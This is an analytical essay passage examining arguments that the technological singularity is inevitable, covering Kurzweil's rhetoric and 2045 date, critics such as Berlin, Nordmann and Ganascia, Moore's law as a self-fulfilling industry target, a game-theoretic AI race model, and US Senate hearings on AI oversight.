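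Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, objected to inevitability on moral grounds. In his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, he attacked the habit of explaining events by vast impersonal forces such as progress, class or the spirit of the age. He argued that if such forces determined everything, it would make no sense to praise or blame anyone, since nobody could have acted differently. Hardly anyone who professes determinism gives up praise and blame, he observed, and doing so would require changing almost everything we say about one another, though he did not claim that this proved determinism false.

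Horner, in *Googling the Future*, applies this to Kurzweil's 2005 book, where Kurzweil writes that the distinction between human and machine "will" disappear, not that it "may". Horner argues that such futurism devalues people's ability to shape technology. That is a fair complaint about the book's language, though Kurzweil also ended his reply to Joy by writing that the story of the century was still unwritten. But Horner also calls technological forecasting essentially fraudulent, which is much too strong. Bostrom answers the milder view that people can prepare for the future without predicting it. He points out that even learning from experience requires predicting that the lessons of the past will still apply.

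The historian David Edgerton raised a different objection in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), arguing that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people actually use. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 took more than half a million horses along with its famous tanks. Old technologies survive for decades beside new ones, most inventions fail, and there is usually more than one way to do a job. A timeline of first appearances hides this and makes history look like a single path. Kurzweil's milestones and most lists of simultaneous inventions are timelines of this kind. They leave out technologies that people could have made but didn't, and those they made and then abandoned, such as Concorde.

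The determinist can reasonably reply to Berlin that free choices are still predictable in large numbers, as they are for insurance companies, so a forecast that somebody will build a machine doesn't remove anyone's responsibility for building it. The determinist can also reply to Edgerton that armies did eventually stop using horses.

The strongest reply to the cases of restraint is that AI may be harder to restrain. Cloned babies and faster flights have a narrow appeal, while intelligence is useful for almost everything, including weapons and making money. AI Impacts expects companies to profit more easily from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine. And if a single powerful system could endanger the world, rules that work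 as well as those for nuclear power would still not be enough.

All of this makes restraint look much harder for AI than for the technologies people have given up so far. It also means the determinist's case depends on how tempting AI is to develop and how hard that development is to inspect. Governments can change both, for instance by making companies pay for the harm they cause or by tracking sales of advanced chips. To show that the singularity is inevitable, the determinist would have to show that every such measure will fail, and to defend the 2045 date, that they will all fail within nineteen years.

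## Inevitability as a means of persuasion

Many critics of the singularity object less to the forecast than to the certainty with which its supporters present it. They argue that readers come to feel the singularity must happen because Kurzweil and others describe it in words such as "law" and "destiny". The evidence, they say, shows at most that it may happen. Somebody could accept this criticism and still expect a singularity in 2045, since it concerns how supporters persuade people, not whether the forecast is true.

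In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) finds a "rhetoric of inevitability" in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which she thinks turns technological progress into a secular story of salvation. In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis on the singularity as an ideology, Stephens (2015) jokes that Kurzweil's future is inevitable "because, well, it is!" The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, who has published equations for his view. The charge is easier to judge by taking each phrase that conveys inevitability and asking what argument would have to replace it.

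### "Law" and "destiny"

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that the law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". People don't usually ask how long a law will last, as they would with a trend. The essay also reports that Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law, the best-known trend, was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If so, chips improved on schedule because companies planned and paid for it, and the schedule would end when their plans changed. Kurzweil answers that something more profound is going on, which is the law of accelerating returns.

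To justify the word "law", Kurzweil would have to show that computing improves at a predictable rate whatever companies plan. He has some evidence, because computing was getting cheaper decades before there was a chip industry to set goals for it. He also has a good reply to the objection that inventors are too unpredictable to obey a law. In his 2011 response to Paul Allen, he pointed out that nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. But physicists can derive the gas laws from how molecules collide, and they know the pressures and temperatures at which the simple versions fail. Nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns from the behaviour of inventors and companies, or worked out when it should fail.

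The word "destiny" suggests that the singularity is good as well as inevitable. Kurzweil introduces his 2005 book as the story of "the destiny of the human-machine civilization". In a talk that the website Edge published in March 2001, he calls ever faster progress "part of our destiny" and describes the idea of stopping it as "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be". That description makes anyone who is content with human beings as they are seem merely nostalgic. The prediction needs an argument that the change would be good and that enough people would choose it.

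Kurzweil anticipated this complaint. In the 2001 essay, he explains that "destiny" and "spiritual quest" describe where technology will end up and are not his reasons for expecting it to get there. His reason is economic, that each small improvement in machine intelligence makes money for somebody, so "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the process. Critics who quote only the word "destiny" should answer this argument, though it proves less than the word suggests. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner and remained capitalist, and it could presumably do the same with one kind of AI.

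### Technology as the actor

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil states his law and expects it to operate even faster "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". He writes that the evolution of technology "seeks to improve capabilities", and in the next sentence that innovators seek to improve things by multiples. Only the innovators can seek anything, but other people's accounts tend to omit them. Business Insider, for example, credits technology's "relentless, predictable, and exponential growth" with bringing humanity to the singularity.

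Presenting the singularity as inevitable leaves out the decisions it depends on. A company has to pay for each new chip factory, and a government has to allow it. Arguing for the prediction would require explaining which organisations are likely to keep developing the technology, what they expect to gain, and what might make them stop.

Kurzweil makes such an argument when he describes his own speech-recognition company. Each slightly more intelligent version of its software sold better than the last. The previous version then sold for about a quarter of the price, and the company could not even give away the one before that. Three surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality, while another, Speech Systems, fell behind and went out of business. This account explains why firms keep improving a product. It also suggests that they would stop if, for example, customers were satisfied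 with the old version or courts made the seller pay for the software's mistakes.

Describing technology as the actor might become literally accurate for self-improving AI. If machines one day design their successors without any help, a writer who calls them the actors is only stating the hypothesis. Kurzweil's prediction that progress will "literally get out of our control" is therefore a debatable claim. But until such machines exist, people decide whether to build them, and describing technology as the actor throughout hides the period in which people have a choice.

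### The exact year

Kurzweil's dates used to be vaguer. In the 1980s, he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In the March 2001 talk, he placed the singularity "somewhere right before the middle of the 21st century". Four years later, he gave the year as 2045, and in an interview with Big Think he described the state of human intelligence in that year as if it were already settled.

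Predicting a single year suggests that the calculation is accurate to within a year or so, but modest changes to Kurzweil's own inputs move the date by decades. An honest prediction would give a range of dates with probabilities, such as a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. These figures are only illustrative, because Kurzweil has not published a range for the singularity.

Still, people can check a prediction that gives an exact year, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. A forecaster who gives one year may also mean it only as his best estimate. Sarosiek objects to a heading in the 2024 book, "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030". Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. "Diligent" and "around" are reasonable qualifications, but "will" is too certain, because the treatments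 do not exist yet and nobody can be sure they will work.

### Opponents as linear thinkers

Kurzweil usually explains disagreement by saying that people imagine the future as a straight line. In the 2005 book, he writes that "almost everyone I meet has a linear view of the future". He calls the experts' version of this view "scientist's pessimism" and says they are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current work that they forget how much better their tools will become. According to Fortune, he said in a speech to about 400 people that it was "remarkable how scientists miss this basic trend".

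In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil writes that when he began to chart the progress of computing forty years ago, no one knew it was exponential. But Gordon Moore had published his observation about transistors in 1965, roughly twenty years earlier.

People do make the mistake Kurzweil describes, of expecting exponential growth to be linear. In the mid-1980s, the internet connected only tens of thousands of computers, and sceptics doubted that it would ever matter. But the number was doubling every year, which meant tens of millions within a decade. Kurzweil's most serious critics, however, don't assume linear growth. Modis expects an S-curve, Huebner sees a decline in innovations per person, and Thorstad argues from diminishing returns. A reply to them has to address demand and the cost of research.

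Some of Kurzweil's examples of linear thinking are now old enough to check. In the 2001 essay, he describes a Nobel laureate who said that nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a century at the current rate of progress, but calculated that acceleration would shorten this to 25 years. Those 25 years ended in early 2026. Chemists have made DNA structures that copy themselves from parts supplied in the laboratory, but nobody has built the self-sufficient machines that worried Bill Joy.

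At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already managed it in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug had reached the market by 2013. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works mainly by reducing appetite. Watson may still prove too cautious, but so far his supposedly linear forecast has been more accurate than Kurzweil's.

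Kurzweil also warns that people can recognise exponential growth but expect it to happen too fast, as he thinks investors did with railways in the 1830s and internet companies in the late 1990s. A critic who says 2045 is too early may be making the same point about him.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann argues in *If and Then* (2007) that writers about future technology often begin with a possibility and then treat it as a fact. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". A sentence begins with a technology that might one day be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, and by then the reader has stopped wondering whether the technology is possible at all.

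His clearest example is ageing. It is fair to say that if scientists ever learned to stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can achieve this soon is already complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and what could slow it down, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

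Nordmann shows how a growth curve can have the same effect. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers, patients who could not move at all were sending a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might communicate as fast as people speak by 2020. Nordmann argues that Moore's law made this sound natural, although nobody at the workshop had claimed that the trend would continue.

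The arithmetic supports him. If 40 bits a minute doubled every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, the rate would reach 5,120 bits by 2020, or 640 letters a minute, which is close to slow speech. The patients' speed had increased twentyfold in four years, and at that pace they would have reached the same level by about 2013. So the 2020 date seems to have come from the computer industry's rate of progress rather than the patients'.

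In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) called the prediction a "fantastic vision" because sending the bits took far more concentration than speaking. In 2023, two Californian teams used brain implants to decode the words that paralysed patients were trying to say, at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. The forecast missed its date by a wide margin, but the idea was less fantastic than Nordmann thought. When a writer presents a conditional claim as certain, readers should ask for the missing evidence, which may turn out to exist.

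The 2005 book has a good example of what Nordmann means, in a passage about how intelligence will spread from Earth through the universe. Kurzweil admits that getting around the speed of light is "highly speculative", though he sees hints that it may be possible. He writes that if there are even subtle exceptions to the limit, "we will ultimately harness this superluminal ability". Two sentences later, he writes that "in any event" the matter of the universe will be transformed into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and calls this the universe's ultimate destiny.

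Nordmann complains that futurists confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. In this passage, Kurzweil goes from a guess about the laws of nature to a definite statement about what people will build. In his 2001 essay, he cites one of the hints, an experiment that timed photons at nearly twice the speed of light, but concedes that the effect cannot carry information. He never claims that anyone will break the light-speed limit, and uses it only to decide whether intelligence will spread quickly or slowly. But he drops the much bigger condition that a superhuman civilisation will exist at all, survive, and want to fill the universe.

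Nordmann's critique can also go too far. Nick Bostrom argues that a world without human-level AI in 2050 is a big assumption, and that people should therefore also consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that Bostrom treats a lack of certainty as a reason to take a possibility seriously. But Bostrom keeps his claim conditional, and low odds can be reason enough to prepare when the stakes are high, as when people insure their houses against fire.

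### Myth and religion

In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher at the Sorbonne, treats the singularity as a myth rather than a scientific forecast, a story that gives history a meaning and an ending. He compares it to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that regarded the material world as a botched creation and hoped to free the spirit from it. In the singularity story, the mind escapes from the body into a machine. Ganascia also distrusts the technology companies that warn about dangerous AI while building it, and likens them to firefighters who start fires.

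Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a similar comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), mainly about Moravec and Kurzweil. Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers were unhappy with the present world and expected a new one, where the faithful would live in perfected bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in predictions that people will live on as software. The apocalyptic writers relied on God to guarantee the outcome, and in his reading the modern predictions rely on evolution instead. The British philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), places Kurzweil at the end of a long series of attempts to escape death through science, after Victorian researchers who tried to contact the dead and Russian revolutionaries who hoped to abolish death.

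These critics can cite many passages from Kurzweil. He describes "our version 1.0 biological bodies" as frail and promises that we will live as long as we want. In the 2001 essay, he lists qualities that people attribute to God, such as infinite knowledge and love, and writes that "evolution moves inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never quite reaches it. But the comparison with religion fits the merger of people and machines much better than it fits Good's intelligence explosion, which does not include a promise of eternal life and might kill everyone.

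Journalists have made cruder versions of the comparison. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* likens Vinge, who cited a science-fiction story in his 1993 paper, to a prophet quoting scripture. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* points out that intelligent, accomplished people also believe in resurrection and reincarnation, so the singularity is not credible just because such people believe in it. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn't Going to Happen* suggests being suspicious of any story about the future in which today's problems disappear and no new ones arise. Kurzweil's story passes at least the second part of this test, because he expects "a few new problems" and writes that the singularity will also make people better at destruction.

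Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make a more careful argument in the 2012 collection that Eden and his colleagues edited. They consider claims about momentous events that nobody has observed and that are far away in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. They argue that such claims need either rational proof or empirical evidence to be respectable. They conclude that belief in the singularity has neither, so it is fideism, meaning belief based on faith alone, but they do not conclude that the singularity won't happen. They think this belief compares badly even with traditional religion, since Descartes and Leibniz at least tried to prove that God exists.

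This charge was too harsh even in 2012. Chalmers had already set out premises for an intelligence explosion, and people can hold a belief for reasons that fall short of proof. It is harsher now that machines do a growing share of AI research, which is some evidence. But the charge still fits anyone who is certain of the outcome, because the evidence does not justify certainty.

Kurzweil replies that he wanted to know when to bring out his inventions and was not looking for a new religion. He compares the problem to surfing, where the timing matters as much as the wave. He told Edge that his view of the future came from his models, not from a "preconceived notion". His childhood offers a little support to both sides. He grew up in a Unitarian church that studied one religion after another, and says the religion of his home was a veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas.

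A forecast is not wrong just because it resembles religion. When Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but later observations supported it. The comparison may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but only evidence about computers and research can settle whether it will happen.

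### How the year spread

*TIME*'s February 2011 cover read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", with an asterisk leading to a smaller line that began "If you believe humans and machines will become one". The cover is a clear example of what Nordmann criticizes, since it puts the "then" in the headline and the "if" in a footnote. A 2024 *TIME* profile described the singularity as the "inevitable destination" in Kurzweil's view and referred readers to the 2011 cover story for his prediction of 2045. He had published the calculation itself in his 2005 book.

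Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in the same month as the *TIME* cover and made the year a deadline. Under the initiative's schedule, people would control robotic bodies with their minds by 2020, move their living brains into such bodies by 2025, transfer their personalities to artificial brains by 2035, and have hologram-like bodies by 2045. By 2026, researchers had shown that patients could move robotic arms through brain implants, but nobody had moved a human brain into a machine. Kurzweil spoke at the initiative's New York congress in 2013, but its schedule did not come from his calculation.

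Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California in 2008. The unaccredited school taught executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies, in courses costing up to $25,000, according to Scientific American. Most of what it taught would be just as useful if the singularity came a century later than predicted, or never. But the school's name, campus and paying students made the singularity sound like an established subject.

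The press also presents Kurzweil's record as a reason to believe the date. Stephens quotes the 2005 book's jacket, which advertised his "twenty-year track record of accurate predictions". In 2019, Mind Matters' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, under a headline saying that we will merge with computers by 2045, credited him with a thirty-year record. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Bill Gates once called him the best at predicting the future of AI, but adds that others have scored his predictions much lower than he does.

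A fixed year also makes a countdown possible. The milestone chart in the 2005 book is titled "Countdown to Singularity", though Kurzweil later insisted that nobody could extend it into the future. The title of his next book on the subject changed "Near" to "Nearer". A journalist in 2026 can report that the singularity is nineteen years away, and readers may take this for news even though the predicted year has not changed since 2005.

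Nordmann suggests a reason why so few experts object. Scientists are quick to challenge extravagant claims in their own field, but in large collaborations they have to trust people from other fields, and everyone hopes the combined result will be wonderful. A neuroscientist may doubt what Kurzweil writes about brains but trust what he writes about chips, while a chip designer may do the reverse. This explanation is plausible, but Nordmann doesn't support it with a survey or case study.

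### Sam Altman's two essays

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written about the same future without using Kurzweil's date. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and would do almost everything in the decades after the next one. "This technological revolution is unstoppable", he wrote, and he treated only the sharing of its wealth as a choice. He proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen.

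*The Gentle Singularity* (2025) opens by stating that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A traveller who falls into a large black hole may notice nothing on crossing its event horizon, but can never turn back. The image implies that the decisive moment has passed, even if readers didn't notice it, so Altman no longer had to argue that the revolution would be unstoppable.

The rest of the 2025 essay is more careful than its opening. Altman writes that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can have novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to work in the real world. He describes progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, whereas Kurzweil's singularity happens when computing crosses a threshold. Altman's version is much harder to test because, if the singularity happens gradually and each wonder soon becomes routine, nobody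 can identify a year in which it failed to arrive.

Altman's use of the word "unstoppable" is worse than an inventor's or a novelist's would be, because he runs one of the few companies that can build the most advanced systems. He was describing his own plans as something nobody controls. He could answer with Vinge's argument that competitors would continue without him, but that shows only that no single company can stop AI.

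### Where the criticism holds

One way to test the critics is to restate Kurzweil's case without the disputed phrases. Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, through several changes of technology. If companies keep paying for improvements and engineers keep finding them, computers will eventually have far more capacity than brains. If the software keeps up, machines may become much more capable than people, perhaps around the middle of the century. This is still a bold forecast with some evidence behind it, so the critics are wrong if they think the singularity is nothing but rhetoric. But readers of this version would ask about each "if", and few would call the outcome inevitable.

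A financial interest in a prediction doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to seek an independent opinion. Singularity University sold courses and Altman sells AI, but their claims may still be right, just as a surgeon who earns money from operations may be right that a patient needs one.

Some critics also use the persuasive devices they criticize. Modis treats the S-curve as a law that every growth process must obey. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* notes that futurists and religious prophets always expect the great event soon, because a distant date would give nobody hope. It then asserts that AI is "centuries away" from matching human intelligence, mainly because scientists do not understand how even a roundworm thinks. First Things' *Singularity Watch* approvingly quotes a journalist who rejects Kurzweil's hope of living indefinitely "because we all know it's wrong", which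 is the kind of intuition Kurzweil warns against.

Nordmann's own argument is open to similar criticism. To show that progress has slowed, he compares his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. The comparison is vivid, but it depends on which inventions he counts, and a reader replied with a list of others, from pacemakers to satellite navigation. He also writes that deaths from cancer and stroke continue "practically unabated", but in the United States the age-adjusted death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between 1960 and the year he wrote.

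Many people who expect a singularity do not call it inevitable. Good thought his machine "more probable than not", and Chalmers attached a condition to every step of his argument. Kurzweil calls the story unfinished in both his 2005 book and his reply to Joy. Sarosiek also reads too much into an imaginary conversation in Kurzweil's 2024 book. When a sceptic called Cassandra asks whether Kurzweil anticipates a neural network that exceeds all human abilities by 2029, he replies "Correct". Sarosiek treats this reply as doctrine, but Kurzweil is only confirming that he anticipates such a network.

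Her objection is much stronger where, by her account, the same book asserts that human-level AI is inevitable. The 2001 essay does this too, in a passage that combines several of the devices. Kurzweil describes "the inevitable emergence of computers that match and ultimately vastly exceed" the human brain as part of our destiny. He attaches no condition or probability to the claim. In the next sentence, he says other forecasters overlook it primarily because of their short-sighted linear view, so readers who doubt the claim have already been told why doubters are wrong. His economic argument supports a forecast that companies will keep trying to build such computers, but not that they will succeed or that nobody will stop them.

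## How belief in an inevitable outcome affects what people do

A prediction about technology can change what companies build. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. If belief in the singularity works the same way, describing the singularity as inevitable could affect whether and when it happens.

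### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law, the best-documented case in technology, began with five data points. In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which was about to release a chip with some 64 components. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the chip engineer Chris Mack explains that Moore was interested in cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until flaws in the silicon ruined too many chips. The number of components that minimized the cost of each one had doubled every year, and Moore predicted that it would keep doubling for ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. By then Intel was preparing a chip with about 32,000, roughly half his forecast.

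Computer History Museum's *1965* says Moore's law began acting as a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1975, when Moore slowed his predicted rate to a doubling every two years. But Moore, interviewed for Mollick's (2006) history of the law, doubted that anybody was planning a business around it at the time. Moore had expected the slowdown because a new kind of memory chip packed its parts so tightly that clever design could save no more space. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown he had expected by 1980 came almost at once.

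Moore's law also looked steadier than it was. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only those close to the limit of what factories could make, and he found none in those years. In 1977 his business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* with a caption that no longer mentioned how the chips were selected, and published a simplified version in *Scientific American*. Mollick thinks these articles convinced the public that growth had been uninterrupted, though he admits his evidence is circumstantial.

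Competition then led companies to treat the forecast as a schedule. Mollick's main example is the generation of memory chips that stored about 64,000 bits. Most American manufacturers used these chips to test methods for the next generation, which made them late. In earlier years, the whole industry would have waited. But Japanese companies had caught up with the help of $250 million from their government, and they upgraded their existing designs instead. They reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans, and by 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales of this type of memory. A company could now lose customers by falling behind the predicted pace or by delaying a chip to get ahead of it.

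Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel depended on other companies for materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up roadmaps to put everyone on the same schedule. This is hard to reconcile with Moore's recollection that nobody took notice in 1975, unless he saw the law's uses later.

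The American industry prepared its first roadmap in 1992, and an international version replaced the national one in 1998. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, describes how they worked:

1. The organisers chose a pace. At first, memory chips were to hold four times as many bits every three years, which means a doubling every 18 months.
2. Groups of experts worked out what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve over the next 15 years to keep up that pace.
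3. They coloured each target white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did. Engineers called the red area the "redbrick wall".
4. Companies were expected to pay for work on the nearest targets, while universities, government laboratories and consortia explored the most distant ones.

Anyone with a budget could look up in the roadmaps which obstacle would stop progress first, and roughly when, though the roadmaps did not set budgets or cover funding programmes. In 2001, for example, nobody knew how to make memory cells as small as the roadmap required for 2013. Researchers started early and had a solution by 2007, and the industry was past the obstacle by 2013. Without a target twelve years ahead, researchers might well have started too late.

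It is harder to say how much the shared target sped up progress. If belief in Moore's law had been the main cause, progress should have accelerated once everyone believed in it. Moore's figures showed a doubling every year before the law had a name. Mollick finds that transistors per square millimetre of memory chip doubled every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, when the law was famous. Moore's figures measure something slightly different, but the target still seems to have done more to prevent delays and keep progress regular than to speed it up.

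From about 1980, part of the smoothness that impressed Kurzweil came from companies that saw the curve and worked to stay on it, much as Randy Isaac of IBM had suggested. Mack goes further, arguing that "nothing about Moore’s Law was inevitable". Kurzweil can still cite the decades before the chip industry existed, but the most famous stretch of the curve is poor evidence of how technology develops regardless of what people decide.

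### Why the chip industry could meet its target

Belief in Moore's law could help fulfil it only because smaller transistors were also better, a quality that The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* calls unusual. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out the scaling rule in 1974. If engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k, it switches k times as fast and the current falls by a factor of k. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor needs only 1/k² of the power. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size without making it hotter. The number of transistors doubles when k is about 1.4. Shrinking a jet engine does not make it faster, cheaper and more efficient, so no roadmap could have produced similar progress in aircraft.

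Dennard's rule broke down in the early 2000s. When transistors got smaller than about 100 nanometres, electrons leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. After that, the main benefit of shrinking transistors was lower cost. Mack reports that by 2015 finished silicon had been getting about 10% more expensive per unit of area each year, while the area of a transistor had been shrinking by about 25%. Each transistor therefore still got about 17.5% cheaper every year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If silicon had become a third more expensive each year, the saving would have disappeared.

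The industry still wanted Moore's law to continue, but according to MIT Technology Review, the 2015 roadmap predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would no longer make economic sense. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), an article in *Nature*, announced that the industry would soon stop pursuing it. Chipmakers have kept packing transistors more densely since 2021, partly with a new generation of printing machines that arrived about fifteen years late, but progress is slower and much more expensive.

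The targets for memory slipped too. According to Kyu's figures, the target in the 2011 roadmap was a memory cell of 0.0002 square micrometres by 2025, but in the 2017 edition even a slightly larger cell was not due until 2033. The shared forecast had helped engineers find what was physically possible, and they revised it when less was possible than they had forecast. Moore later observed that people had come to connect his law with nearly any exponential change in technology, but most of those technologies have no equivalent of Dennard's rule.

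### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They ask why people disagree about whether AGI will transform society, leaving aside whether AGI would be good or bad. Transformationalists expect it to transform society, and sceptics doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
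|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Sam Altman) | It is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Nick Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Such predictions are worth attempting, but the transformationalists use the wrong models (Modis) |

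Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak transformationalists have borrowed more from the strong ones than they realise. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on surveys of experts. But only 31% of invitees replied to the more recent of these surveys, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People at such conferences probably took AGI seriously already, and many probably knew the singularity literature, so the survey could make their existing beliefs look like a finding. However, Fisher and Severini don't show that singularity writers changed anybody's answer, and later surveys have invited a much wider range of AI researchers.

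They trace the disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge alone does not answer.

The first question is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it if it did. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program does not understand anything, however well it performs. Someone who thinks intelligence is inherently biological will not expect an intelligence explosion in machines, however cheap computing becomes.

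Forecasters disagree about how much history to use and how far ahead to look. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang and continues it past 2045. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

The last question is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, meaning obstacles in one field that hold up progress in others. If bottlenecks grow faster, each new innovation takes more time and effort, and progress stagnates. If the two grow equally fast, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, leading to the kind of world that singularity writers expect. Fisher and Severini cite Bloom and his colleagues' estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence against the third possibility.

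They think no scientific proof can settle any of these questions. That seems about right for the first two, at least for now, but too strong for the last one. Whether innovations outpace bottlenecks is hard to measure, but economists do try. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, have estimated whether AI research can accelerate itself.

Fisher and Severini are right that transformationalists have a lot to prove, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. Someone who is 80% confident of each favourable answer, and treats the three as independent, should be only about 51% confident of the conclusion (0.8³ = 0.512). Strong transformationalists have to be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini regard as closer to faith in technology than to science.

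### When expectations start a race

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. They draw on Vinge's argument that people who are sure somebody will build such a machine want to be first, and that their efforts bring it closer. Admitting how uncertain the outcome is would give governments and companies more room to decide what happens.

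A simple model helps show when this could be true. Two companies each choose to race or hold back, and the numbers measure how good each result is for the company making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. Two companies with these preferences will race if each expects the other to race, and will hold back if each is confident enough that the other will too. Fisher and Severini are right in this case, because the outcome depends on what the companies expect.

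If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a change in belief makes no difference. Only a change in the rewards would help, such as a law with penalties. Fisher and Severini don't say which case describes the AI industry. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no evidence about how any company made its decisions.

Belief and rivalry have also failed to produce intelligent machines before. As with transistors, a race can only speed up the arrival of something that engineers are able to build. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. All three governments spent heavily, partly out of fear of one another, and none came close to achieving human intelligence in a machine.

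### Inevitability in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, investigated how such beliefs entered American politics. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped passages from the hearings by theme, and looked for assumptions that industry representatives and senators shared.

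She found that the speakers assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies building AI were serving American values. Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry seems exaggerated. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one passage but gives a total of 21 participants elsewhere, which would make industry representatives about half.

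Leach presents inevitability as an idea that industry representatives put forward and senators took up. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators at the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". But Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, so he cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. A study of transcripts can show that politicians and executives talked alike, but not who persuaded whom.

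Her most important example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. In March 2023 an open letter had asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of its signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing. At that hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with very few law enforcers.

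Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Senator Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow AI, or to shape it meaningfully, would not happen. She is right about slowing it. But Blumenthal complained that the gold rush had no rules, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of the most powerful models. His belief seems to have led him to rule out a pause but not regulation. No leading company paused in 2023, as he had predicted. But as a senator he could have proposed a pause, so he was partly predicting what he and his colleagues would do.

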